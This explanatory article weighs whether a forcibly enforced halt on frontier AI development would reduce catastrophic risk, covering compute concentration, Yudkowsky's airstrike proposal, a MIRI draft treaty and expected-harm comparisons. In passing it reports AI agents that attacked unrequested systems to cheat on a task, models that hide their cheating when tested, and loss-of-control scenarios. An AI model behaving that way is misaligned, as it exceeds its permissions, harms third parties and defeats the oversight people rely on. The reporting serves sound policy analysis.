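# Would halting AI development by threat of force reduce or increase catastrophic risk?

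## What an enforced halt is and what it is meant to prevent

An enforced halt is a stop to the development of more capable artificial intelligence (AI), backed by threats of penalties up to military force. Some researchers and policy writers want a worldwide halt because they fear that AI far more capable than people would kill or disempower humanity, and they doubt that competing companies and states will stop building it voluntarily. Critics reply that nobody would believe the threats, or that carrying them out would start wars and lead developers to work in secret. Both sides want to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but they disagree about whether threats of force would lower or raise it.

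### How a frontier model is made

A halt would apply first to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train these models on examples instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, explains that developers pass the examples through a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, and a learning algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. Those connection strengths are the model's "weights", and anyone who copies them has the model.

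Developers begin by collecting and cleaning data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through a neural network, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, which needs less computation and more human labour, developers reward the outputs they want (a correct proof, working code) and penalise the rest. They then connect the model to tools such as a web browser, so that it can work as an "agent", carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Developers never choose the model's behaviour directly, and they cannot fully predict it.

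The need for compute keeps the number of AI developers small. Compute means the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, or the chips that supply it. A single AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and demand exceeds supply, according to the *Topic Overview* (2026) of the chip market by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Josh You calculated in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company plans to spend up to that amount, and very few organisations can pay such sums.

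The chips are also in relatively few places. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports an Epoch AI count of just over 60 very large data centres, running or under construction, that make up about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Compute is even more concentrated by country. Since 2022, about 72% of global compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, sees an opening for restraint because frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute from one very specific supply chain. That opening may narrow, because developers can now spread training over several sites and can cheaply train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. But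 distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so it spreads capabilities and does not by itself advance the frontier.

Chips alone do not make models better. Researchers have ideas, and compute tests them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows a simple model of this from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

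With these exponents, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by about 46%, and doubling compute alone speeds it up by about 37%. Labour here includes work that AI systems do. If a ban froze research compute and AI then multiplied research labour tenfold, progress would still run about three and a half times as fast as before. The exponents are rough, but they illustrate why capping chips is not the same as stopping AI development.

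As of December 2026, AI already does a good part of this labour. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI "is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". That same month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, attributed 80% of the past year's speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because Anthropic also had much more compute for experiments.

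### The catastrophes at issue

This debate often refers to two kinds of future AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed the best humans at nearly all of them. No agreed test shows when a system has become either, so a ban that depends on either term would be hard to apply.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists four catastrophes that a policy on advanced AI should avoid. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and favour an eventual global halt. Their list is useful even to people who disagree, because it includes dangers that a halt might itself cause.

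The first danger a halt is meant to prevent is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims people did not intend and people can no longer stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for it: the systems must be capable enough to undermine human control, they must have a tendency to use those capabilities that way, and people must have deployed them where they have the access to do harm. The tendency can arise without malice. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to do something that fit its training but wasn't what the researchers intended, a failure called misalignment.

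Researchers disagree about how likely this is on a large scale. Barnett and Scher think that building superintelligence soon would by default lead to loss of control, and that human extinction would likely follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, treats the likelihood and timing of loss of control as uncertain and describes the systems of that time as not yet capable of it. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an assigned task. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, nevertheless fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over much of the internet. This is a forecast by one informed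 person whose company is competing to develop AI. The incident is firmer evidence, and it fits all three conditions on a small scale.

The second danger is misuse, in which people use AI, through malice or carelessness, to cause mass harm, for instance by making a biological weapon. A safe and obedient model does not remove this danger, since the fault lies with the person giving the orders. The third is war between great powers over AI, which could break out if one side fears that the other is about to gain a decisive military advantage. The last is permanent authoritarian rule, in which whoever controls the most powerful AI uses it to make a regime impossible to remove.

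Supporters of a halt mainly want to prevent loss of control over AI. The effect of a threat of force on the risk of war is far less clear, because it might prevent one war and start another. Its effect on the risk of authoritarian rule is similarly unclear. Carlsmith thinks the case for well-designed restraint is strong, but he worries most that international versions would concentrate power or cede ground to authoritarian states.

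### How proposals for a halt differ

People who say "stop AI" may mean very different things, and much of the difference comes down to four features.

A halt could be sudden, with a government ordering every large training run to end next week. Barnett and Scher would prefer that the world first build what they call an Off Switch, the legal, technical and institutional means of shutting down dangerous projects everywhere, and use it when there is political will. A sudden halt gives developers little time to rush ahead of the deadline, but it also gives inspectors little time to prepare.

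Proposals also vary in how complete the stop is. Carlsmith uses "red-lighting" to mean forbidding further progress, and "green-lighting" to mean approving the next step once developers have shown it to be safe. On most accounts, a halt is meant to gain time for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend). Red-lighting is easier to state, but it can hold back this research, much of which requires studying advanced AI systems. Completeness also depends on whether the ban covers only large training runs or also research that lets developers do more with each chip, which Carlsmith judges much harder to monitor.

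A company can halt its own AI development, and a state can halt development by all the companies on its territory, but binding other states is much harder. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about domestic regulation, where a government already has the power to make and enforce rules. No body has that power over the whole world, and he doubts that anyone should want one to have it.

The last feature is the penalty, and here the range is enormous:

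- Criminal law can punish an executive or engineer who breaks the ban, but only where the state has jurisdiction.
- Denial of chips starves a project of compute and works only while its makers have no other supplier.
- Sanctions cut a country or company off from trade or finance.
- Sabotage damages a project, for example through a cyberattack on a data centre, and the attacker may be able to deny it.
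- Military strikes destroy the buildings openly, and may kill the people inside.

All of these count as enforcement, but the arguments about war mostly concern the last two. An argument that is sound for prison sentences may not hold at all for missiles.

Pacing differs from an enforced halt because it means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. In Amodei's version, companies take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirm this, while training and technical progress continue. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, likewise asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, not a stop. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build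 AI safely. His company would lose a great deal from a halt, so his arguments should be examined closely, but this is not a reason to dismiss them.

A voluntary pause has no penalty for those who continue. In 2023 Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and other prominent people signed an open letter calling for a temporary one. Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?* noted about seven months later that the pause had not happened. Competition helps explain why. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, national security specialist Connor Martin describes each company as unwilling to slow down without some assurance that its rivals will not take advantage. Supporters of enforcement would provide that assurance by punishing anyone who continues. A legislature could also set a legal limit on the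 pace of AI development and penalize violations, so whether to use penalties is a separate choice from whether to halt.

### The vocabulary of threats

Deterrence means threatening someone to keep them from starting an action, as when a shopkeeper puts up a sign promising to prosecute thieves. Compellence means threatening someone to make them stop or reverse an action already under way, as when a landlord tells a tenant to turn off the music or face eviction. The difference matters for AI because the leading companies are already training frontier models. Threatening a country with no frontier programme would be deterrence, but threatening the United States or China would mostly be compellence, and they would have to give up something they already have.

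Either sort of threat depends on credibility, which is how strongly the target believes that whoever makes the threat can and will carry it out. Parents who threaten to cancel a holiday they have already paid for have little credibility, because the penalty would hurt them too. Threats usually come with a red line, a stated limit that is supposed to trigger the response if the target crosses it.

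A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. Bombing a half-built data centre would be preventive because the attacker would be acting on a forecast, before anyone had trained a dangerous model there.

### The question

A halt has to be compared with continued AI development, which carries its own risks of loss of control, misuse, and war as states watch a rival pull ahead. Barnett and Scher rate four possible courses for the risk of each of the four catastrophes.

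| Course of events | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in, such as permanent authoritarian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt by international coordination | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Halt through mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| US government project racing for dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development under light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |

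These ratings are the judgements of two advocates of a halt, and nobody has measured any of them. In the first two rows, the rating for war is low for a halt that the great powers agree on and enforce together, and high for one they impose on each other by threat. An enforced halt could resemble either row, or fall between them, with most states in agreement and a few under threat.

The course of events without a halt is also changing. In September 2026 the heads of several rival American AI companies called for a slowdown, and Amodei has since proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. If such measures work, a halt would have less danger to reduce. A halt would also delay whatever benefits safe AI could bring, but that loss bears on whether a halt would be good overall. The question here is only whether a serious attempt to stop AI development by threat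 of force would make the four catastrophes, taken together, more or less likely than they would otherwise be.

The word "attempt" matters because a government can choose to make a threat and cannot choose whether it works. Let *s* be the chance that the halt holds. Let *H* be the chance of catastrophe if it holds, *F* the chance if the attempt fails, and *B* the chance on the course the world would otherwise take. The attempt lowers the risk only if

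*s* × *H* + (1 − *s*) × *F* < *B*

*H* is above zero even for a halt that holds for years. A strike to enforce it might escalate, or a covert AI programme might succeed without the enforcers noticing. Unused chips and ideas might also build up (an overhang) and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the halt ends. *F* could well be higher than *B*, because a failed threat may lead to war or make rivals race harder and in secret. In that case, attempting a halt could raise the overall risk even if a halt that held would be very safe.

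## What the proposals would ban and what they threaten

How likely a halt is to hold, and how much damage its failure would do, depend on what it bans, who punishes violations, and how quickly a warning leads to an attack. Supporters of force have published several very different sets of terms. One widely reported plan for strikes on data centres is meant to keep China from reaching AGI first and would not halt AI development.

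### Air strikes on data centres

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known demand for force in a March 2023 article for TIME. He had refused to sign that month's open letter for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little. He believed that making superintelligence safe could easily take thirty years and that a first attempt that went wrong would kill everyone.

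Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on new large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Countries would shut down every large cluster of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that most developers use to train AI) and track all GPUs sold. They would also cap the compute that anyone could use to train a model, and lower the cap over time, because better algorithms would let developers train more capable models on the same chips. He didn't give a figure for the cap or name a body to carry out inspections or enforce it. He considered exempting AI trained only for biology, but would drop the exemption if it complicated matters at all.

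Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The strike would be preventive, and the article includes no steps between the discovery and the bombing. A day later, he added that enforcing a treaty might also mean sanctions that starve families. He wanted people to see that harm plainly, because he thinks all law ultimately rests on force.

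Some readers thought Eliezer Yudkowsky was calling for nuclear strikes. He replied that he still supports the taboo on using nuclear weapons first, and that he was proposing to bomb a banned data centre with conventional weapons, even if it belonged to a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate. Under his proposal, if Russia built a large cluster that Britain, the United States and China believed could kill everyone, they would attack it even if they were certain of a nuclear reply. Russia's worst mistake would be to assume that they were bluffing. Announcing the threat well in advance guards against that mistake, but does not help if Russia believes the threat and builds anyway.

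Yudkowsky admitted that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that an alliance ready to bomb countries that had not signed would be extraordinary. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

In 2025 he and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, proposes that members monitor compliance and first put pressure on a state that breaks the ban. They might have to use military force if that state were determined to continue. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept limited strikes, and even war if the other state chose to escalate. They think eighty years without superintelligence might be enough.

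They also expect that force would rarely be necessary, because a government that understood the danger would have no reason to build the banned AI. They argue that people who worry about defectors are picturing a gamble with a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They concede that some reckless state might take those odds, but they think the real odds are far worse.

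This is a weak point in their case. Many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A leader who believed those experts would see building superintelligence as much closer to a gamble than to certain death. The threat of force would then have to provide most of the restraint that, in the book's account, comes from understanding the danger.

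### The draft agreement: training runs and chips

Scher and colleagues, four researchers at MIRI, drafted fifteen treaty articles to show what a ban would look like. They start by explaining why a partial ban would be weak. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, they think the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

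So the two countries would lead a coalition that aims to include every country. They would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, and both would have to consent to every proactive decision it makes. A Coalition Technical Body would set and monitor the detailed limits, and either country could veto its decisions. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips and has a disputed status, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound without signing, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

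The limits on training use FLOP, or floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps that make up a calculation:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a new model.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, nobody may give further training to a model that existed before the agreement.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must open its code and data to inspectors and use only techniques from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must each approve the run in writing.
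- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the ceiling. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the ceiling by then. Many of their developers had published the weights, which no government can recall, so the draft would let people keep using these models and restrict only retraining. The Technical Body could also allow larger runs for purposes it judged safe, such as medicine, self-driving cars or safety evaluations.

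A separate rule would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into such facilities and submit a register, which it would then update at least every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them.

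The number 16 comes from how long a cheat would need. With low-precision arithmetic and the chips busy half the time, a cluster of that size performs

16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second

At that speed, someone with a small hidden cluster could finish a 10^22 FLOP run, which is supposed to be monitored, in about a week. A forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would take two years.

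Better algorithms would undo this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, after a little more than four years a training run of 10^22 FLOP would produce what takes 10^24 today, and anyone could do it in a week on unmonitored chips. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

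### The draft agreement: research and non-members

For that reason the draft would also ban some research, which it describes as "normally a bad idea" but unavoidable here. The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to spread a training run over scattered sites, and improvements in AI chips and chip manufacturing. The Technical Body would class this work as either monitored or prohibited, and members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Applied research, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

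Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in related fields and to punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists, track where they worked and place auditors inside risky organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, but they acknowledge that a small group working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be far harder to find.

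A bigger difficulty is that models now do a good part of AI research, and a halt on the draft's terms would leave them in use. The draft says that in August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running, so it concentrates on stopping new training. It warns that once a model could automate much of AI research, an agreement would also have to control how people used it, through more invasive inspections. Inspectors would have to tell forbidden research apart from ordinary work on the same chips.

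Members would by default deny AI chips and the machines for making them to countries that refused to join. Scher and colleagues present this partly as a reward for joining, because members could own and use such hardware under supervision. The ban would also apply to non-members, and members could attack a project in a non-member state on the same grounds as one in a member state.

A country that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and, within that time, surrender or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It could still be attacked afterwards if it worked towards superintelligence. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built its bomb despite sanctions, and the draft's terms are meant to close off that route. The drawback is that a state that never agreed to the rules would face their harshest penalties.

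### The draft agreement: from a complaint to an attack

Between members, enforcement would normally move up in steps:

1. A country raises its concern. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain.
2. The Executive Council can order a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site. The host must give access within 24 hours, and no country has to accept more than 20 of these a year.
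3. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions.
4. The Council can recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware.

Protective Actions are supposed to be a last resort. Outside emergencies, a country should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attack must be proportionate, and the attacker must limit harm to civilians where practical. It may not use the attack to take territory or change a regime, and it must announce what it is targeting and what would make it stop. The other members promise not to retaliate.

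The trigger for force is "credible evidence" that someone is carrying out, or is about to carry out, forbidden activities aimed at superintelligence. The evidence need not show the developer's intent, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. A secret training run could therefore meet the test even if it were smaller than many that companies carried out openly in 2025. The only remaining limit on a missile strike would be the requirement that force be necessary and proportionate.

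The procedure is also weakest where it matters most, in a dispute between the United States and China. Council decisions need consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself. A member can also take Protective Actions on its own judgement before the Council reviews them, again by consensus. In a dispute between the two leading powers, each side would be left threatening to attack the other's data centres. That is close to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed arrangement in which states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher, who also co-wrote the draft, rated the risk of war as high under such mutual threats, and a single veto could make their coordinated halt depend on them.

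There might not be much time for early steps such as sanctions. On the same assumptions as before, a data centre with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would pass the 10^24 ceiling in about three hours, and would do a hundred times as much in twelve days. Inspectors on site would probably notice, but a government that had decided to break the ban could expel them. Scher and colleagues considered having countries destroy their chips and chip factories, after which a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild, but decided against it to preserve the benefits of existing AI. Keeping the chips makes the ban more attractive to join, but it leaves less time for sanctions to work before someone resorts to sabotage.

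The legal basis is also weak. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which protects self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack. Members could agree to treat it as one, but a non-member would not have accepted that definition and would have every reason to call the bombing of its data centre an act of war.

### The draft agreement: how the ban starts and ends

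Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual path in six stages, which they call hypothetical and not a recommendation. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems each year, and warn each other before large training runs. After that they would test inspection methods and negotiate the limits. The full agreement, with its penalties, would take effect only in the fourth stage. The fifth stage is for solving the safety problems and the sixth for building superintelligence.

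The slow start would give inspectors practice, but the draft itself warns that delay spreads chips more widely and gives states time to build secret facilities. The draft sets no dates for the stages.

The ban would have no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it: a field of alignment research with years of demonstrated success, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. They expect this could take decades. No measurement would show when researchers had met the conditions, and since changes need the consent of both leading powers, either could keep the ban in place after the other was satisfied. They also foresee that the ban could break down if leaders come to fear a hidden project so much that they consider scrapping the agreement and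 building superintelligence themselves.

### Strikes to keep a national lead

Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines how AGI could change the rivalry between the United States and China. Stokes, who works at CNAS and was a national security official in the Obama administration, considers what the United States should do if China is about to reach AGI first, or already has, rather than proposing that everyone stop.

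Stokes recommends in his report that officials hold "a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene". He also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI, better tracking of progress towards AGI, and preparations to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, describes the report as a call for readiness drills that go as far as strikes on Chinese data centres. The exercise Stokes recommends is milder than that, and it could easily end with officials deciding that a strike would be a mistake.

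Still, Stokes takes force seriously as an option. He writes that a state which had fallen behind could sabotage the leading state's systems through infiltrators or cyberattacks, and Wilkins quotes him as saying that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". But a French news report, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes his warning that bombing would be the most dangerous course and the most likely to lead to war.

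His own analysis gives further reasons for caution. CNAS emphasises that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power and might not be able to. AGI might also arrive gradually or unnoticed, leaving no clear moment to intervene. A president who ordered a strike would accept a serious risk of war to prevent an advantage of unknown size, without knowing how close China was to AGI.

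Such a strike would also do much less to prevent loss of control than a general halt. American companies would keep training more capable models. With China set back, they might feel able to take more care, but nothing would require them to. China would also find the demand harder to accept than a shared ban, since it would be giving up AGI while the United States continued. Counting Stokes among the supporters of an enforced halt is misleading, even though the same buildings would be the targets.

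### Bans in national law

A government can also use force at home, through courts and police. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of September 2026 would ban superintelligence in the United States. Such a law carries little risk of war, but it doesn't bind developers abroad. If the six-month estimate is roughly right, an American ban would mostly change which country leads in AI, unless similar bans quickly followed elsewhere.

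Scher and colleagues point out that American law already contains many of the tools needed. The government can take private property, which could include chips, for public purposes if it pays the owners. It posts two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant and can order inventors to keep sensitive discoveries secret. The legal basis for restricting research is less certain. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. Whether this violates freedom of speech remains unsettled because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it.

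ControlAI, a London-based campaign group, wants governments to ban superintelligence first in national law and then by treaty, because nobody yet knows how to control it. Its 2024 plan would keep the ban in place for twenty years. A fixed term gives companies and researchers an end date to plan around, which an indefinite ban does not, but twenty years is only a guess at how long safety research will take. Unlike a national law, a treaty would again raise the problem of what to do about a country that will not comply.

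| Proposal | What it would stop | Who enforces | Trigger | Escalation | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | All large training runs and GPU clusters | Allied states, including nuclear powers | A non-member builds a cluster | Air strike, even at the risk of nuclear retaliation | Indefinite |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Frontier AI development | States that sign the treaty | A state presses ahead despite pressure | Pressure, then limited force, then war if the target escalates | None fixed; eighty years might be enough |
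| MIRI draft, 2025 | Training above 10^24 FLOP; research towards superintelligence | Coalition led by the US and China; members can also act alone | Credible evidence of forbidden work, by members or non-members | Inspection, sanctions, sabotage, military attack | When the US and China agree it is safe |
| Stokes, 2026 | China reaching AGI first | United States | None fixed; an exercise would explore it | Options range from cyberattack to bombing | None stated |
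| National bans (Sanders, ControlAI) | Superintelligence | National governments; later a treaty, for ControlAI | A breach of the law | Legal penalties at home | Repeal; twenty years in ControlAI's plan |

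## Whether preventing extinction can justify risking war

Anyone who threatens to bomb a data centre accepts that the threat might end in war. Yudkowsky said so openly in 2023, when he asked governments to put preventing extinction by AI ahead of preventing a full nuclear exchange. The core of the argument is that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone and a war would not. To justify force, though, it needs four premises:

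1. Superintelligence that nobody can control would probably kill everyone.
2. A war, even a nuclear one, would leave survivors who could rebuild.
3. Threatening force would make it less likely that someone builds such a superintelligence.
4. No less dangerous measure would work as well.

To support the first premise, Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that engineers normally find faults by trial and error, but a system far smarter than people might allow only one trial, because it could hide its aims until nobody could stop it. He adds that recent models often notice when someone is testing them, and may try to hide that they cheated. This is good evidence that tests will miss some faults, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would try to kill everyone, or succeed.

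Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that if someone admits humanity might realistically have to hold back AI development to survive, but still rules out doing so, then "our plan is to die" if holding back proves necessary. This argument doesn't require extinction to be probable, and it is a strong reason to have some means of stopping. Whether missiles are an acceptable means depends on the other three premises.

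### The comparison as an inequality

Let *p* be the chance of an AI catastrophe without the halt and *q* the chance with it. Let *w*0 be the chance of a major war without the halt and *w* the chance with it. Count the harm of an AI catastrophe as 1, and let *s* be the harm of the war on that scale. (In the earlier formula *s* was the chance that a halt holds. Here *q* and *w* already average over halts that hold and halts that fail.) Expected harm is *p* + *w*0 × *s* without the halt and *q* + *w* × *s* with it, so the halt lowers expected harm if

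*p* − *q* > (*w* − *w*0) × *s*

This ignores overlap between the outcomes. A war and an AI catastrophe could both happen, and adding their death tolls would then count some people twice. A war could also lower the AI risk by wrecking the chip supply, or raise it by pushing frightened governments to deploy AI they haven't tested. The numbers below are invented to show how the comparison works.

| | Higher AI risk | Lower AI risk |
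|---|---|---|
| *p*, AI catastrophe without the halt | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| *q*, AI catastrophe with the halt | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| *w*, war with the halt | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| *w*0, war without the halt | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| *s*, harm of the war | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reduction in AI risk, *p* − *q* | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Added harm from war, (*w* − *w*0) × *s* | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Does the halt lower expected harm? | Yes | No |

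With these war figures, a halt has to cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than 2.5 percentage points. A halt that halved the chance would meet that threshold if *p* were above 5%, while one that cut it by only a quarter, as in the right-hand column, would need *p* to be above 10%. Many expert estimates of *p* are between 5% and 10% or close to it, so a modest disagreement about *p* can reverse the answer.

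A badly enforced halt could make *q* larger than *p*, for instance by driving developers to work in secret or by delaying safety work. With *p* = 0.20 and *q* = 0.22, the left side is −0.02, so the halt could pass the test only by making war less likely. If *w*0 were 0.06 and *w* were 0.01, the right side would be −0.025 and the halt would pass narrowly.

A halt could conceivably lower the risk of war, because an AI race carries its own risk of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that AI gives rivals a motive for a preventive strike and could also help a state locate its enemy's missiles and submarines. That would weaken the threat of retaliation that now discourages a nuclear first strike. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also lists miscalculation and the speed of machines among the dangers of arms racing. A halt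 that the great powers agreed on could ease some of this pressure, although they would keep the military AI they already had.

The value of *s* matters just as much, and it is partly a moral choice. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) counts people alive today, so cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves more than eight million lives in expectation. By the same arithmetic, adding 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a war that kills half of humanity causes more than four million deaths in expectation. Someone who also counts everyone who might be born later will think extinction far worse than any war with survivors, and might set *s* at 0.01. The result of the right-hand example then reverses, because the added harm from war falls to 0.0005.

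So a government could justify risking nuclear war over a tiny chance of extinction by giving enough weight to future generations. That reasoning fails if the survivors of the war never recover, and it is weaker if the AI catastrophe would leave people alive but powerless. A very low *s* is also an example of all-or-nothing thinking. *Today’s AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, warns that equating AI with nuclear attack invites this kind of thinking, which it says made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

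### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, 1,321 estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures. AI Impacts asked about such outcomes in four ways, and its *FAQ* reports a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other.

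Individual estimates are far more scattered. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, and Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collect these:

- Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs: much less likely than a nuclear holocaust
- Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment: above 10% within ten years
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks: 10% to 20%
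- Dario Amodei: 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome
- Elon Musk: around 20%
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind: about 50%, with no time limit given
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI: 70% within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown
- Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher: 99.99%

These estimates do not all cover the same event over the same period. Hinton himself told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure like 10% sounds scientific when no data supports it. She is right that nobody can derive it from past cases, but that doesn't make the danger zero. The lack of data undermines certainty that *p* is tiny as much as certainty that it is large.

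AI models agree about existential risk from AI much more than people do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the 2023 survey question to 241 models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. This result adds little evidence, because the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing and have probably absorbed the same published guesses.

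The inequality depends on the difference between *p* and *q*, which few surveys ask about. The closest estimates are forecasts from May and June 2026 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. It asked experts for the chance that, by 2100, AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Their median forecast was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. That gap of eight percentage points would easily outweigh the war risk in the examples above.

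However, the experts were comparing fast progress with slow progress, and nobody asked them about a halt that governments enforce with military force. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, but its current share of the work at leading companies suggests it is already more than that. A forced halt would start from today's more capable models, so it might not reduce the risk to 2%.

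A mathematical model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives a much larger difference. The chance of global catastrophe is 80% if developers race and 6.7% if they all observe a 24-month pause. If only the leader pauses, and uses the time for safety work, it is 29%. These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Doubling the time AI takes to reach full power at top speed, from 18 months to 36, raises the chance of catastrophe under the same mutual pause to 26.1%. The mutual-pause figures also depend on everyone complying, which is what a threat is supposed to achieve.

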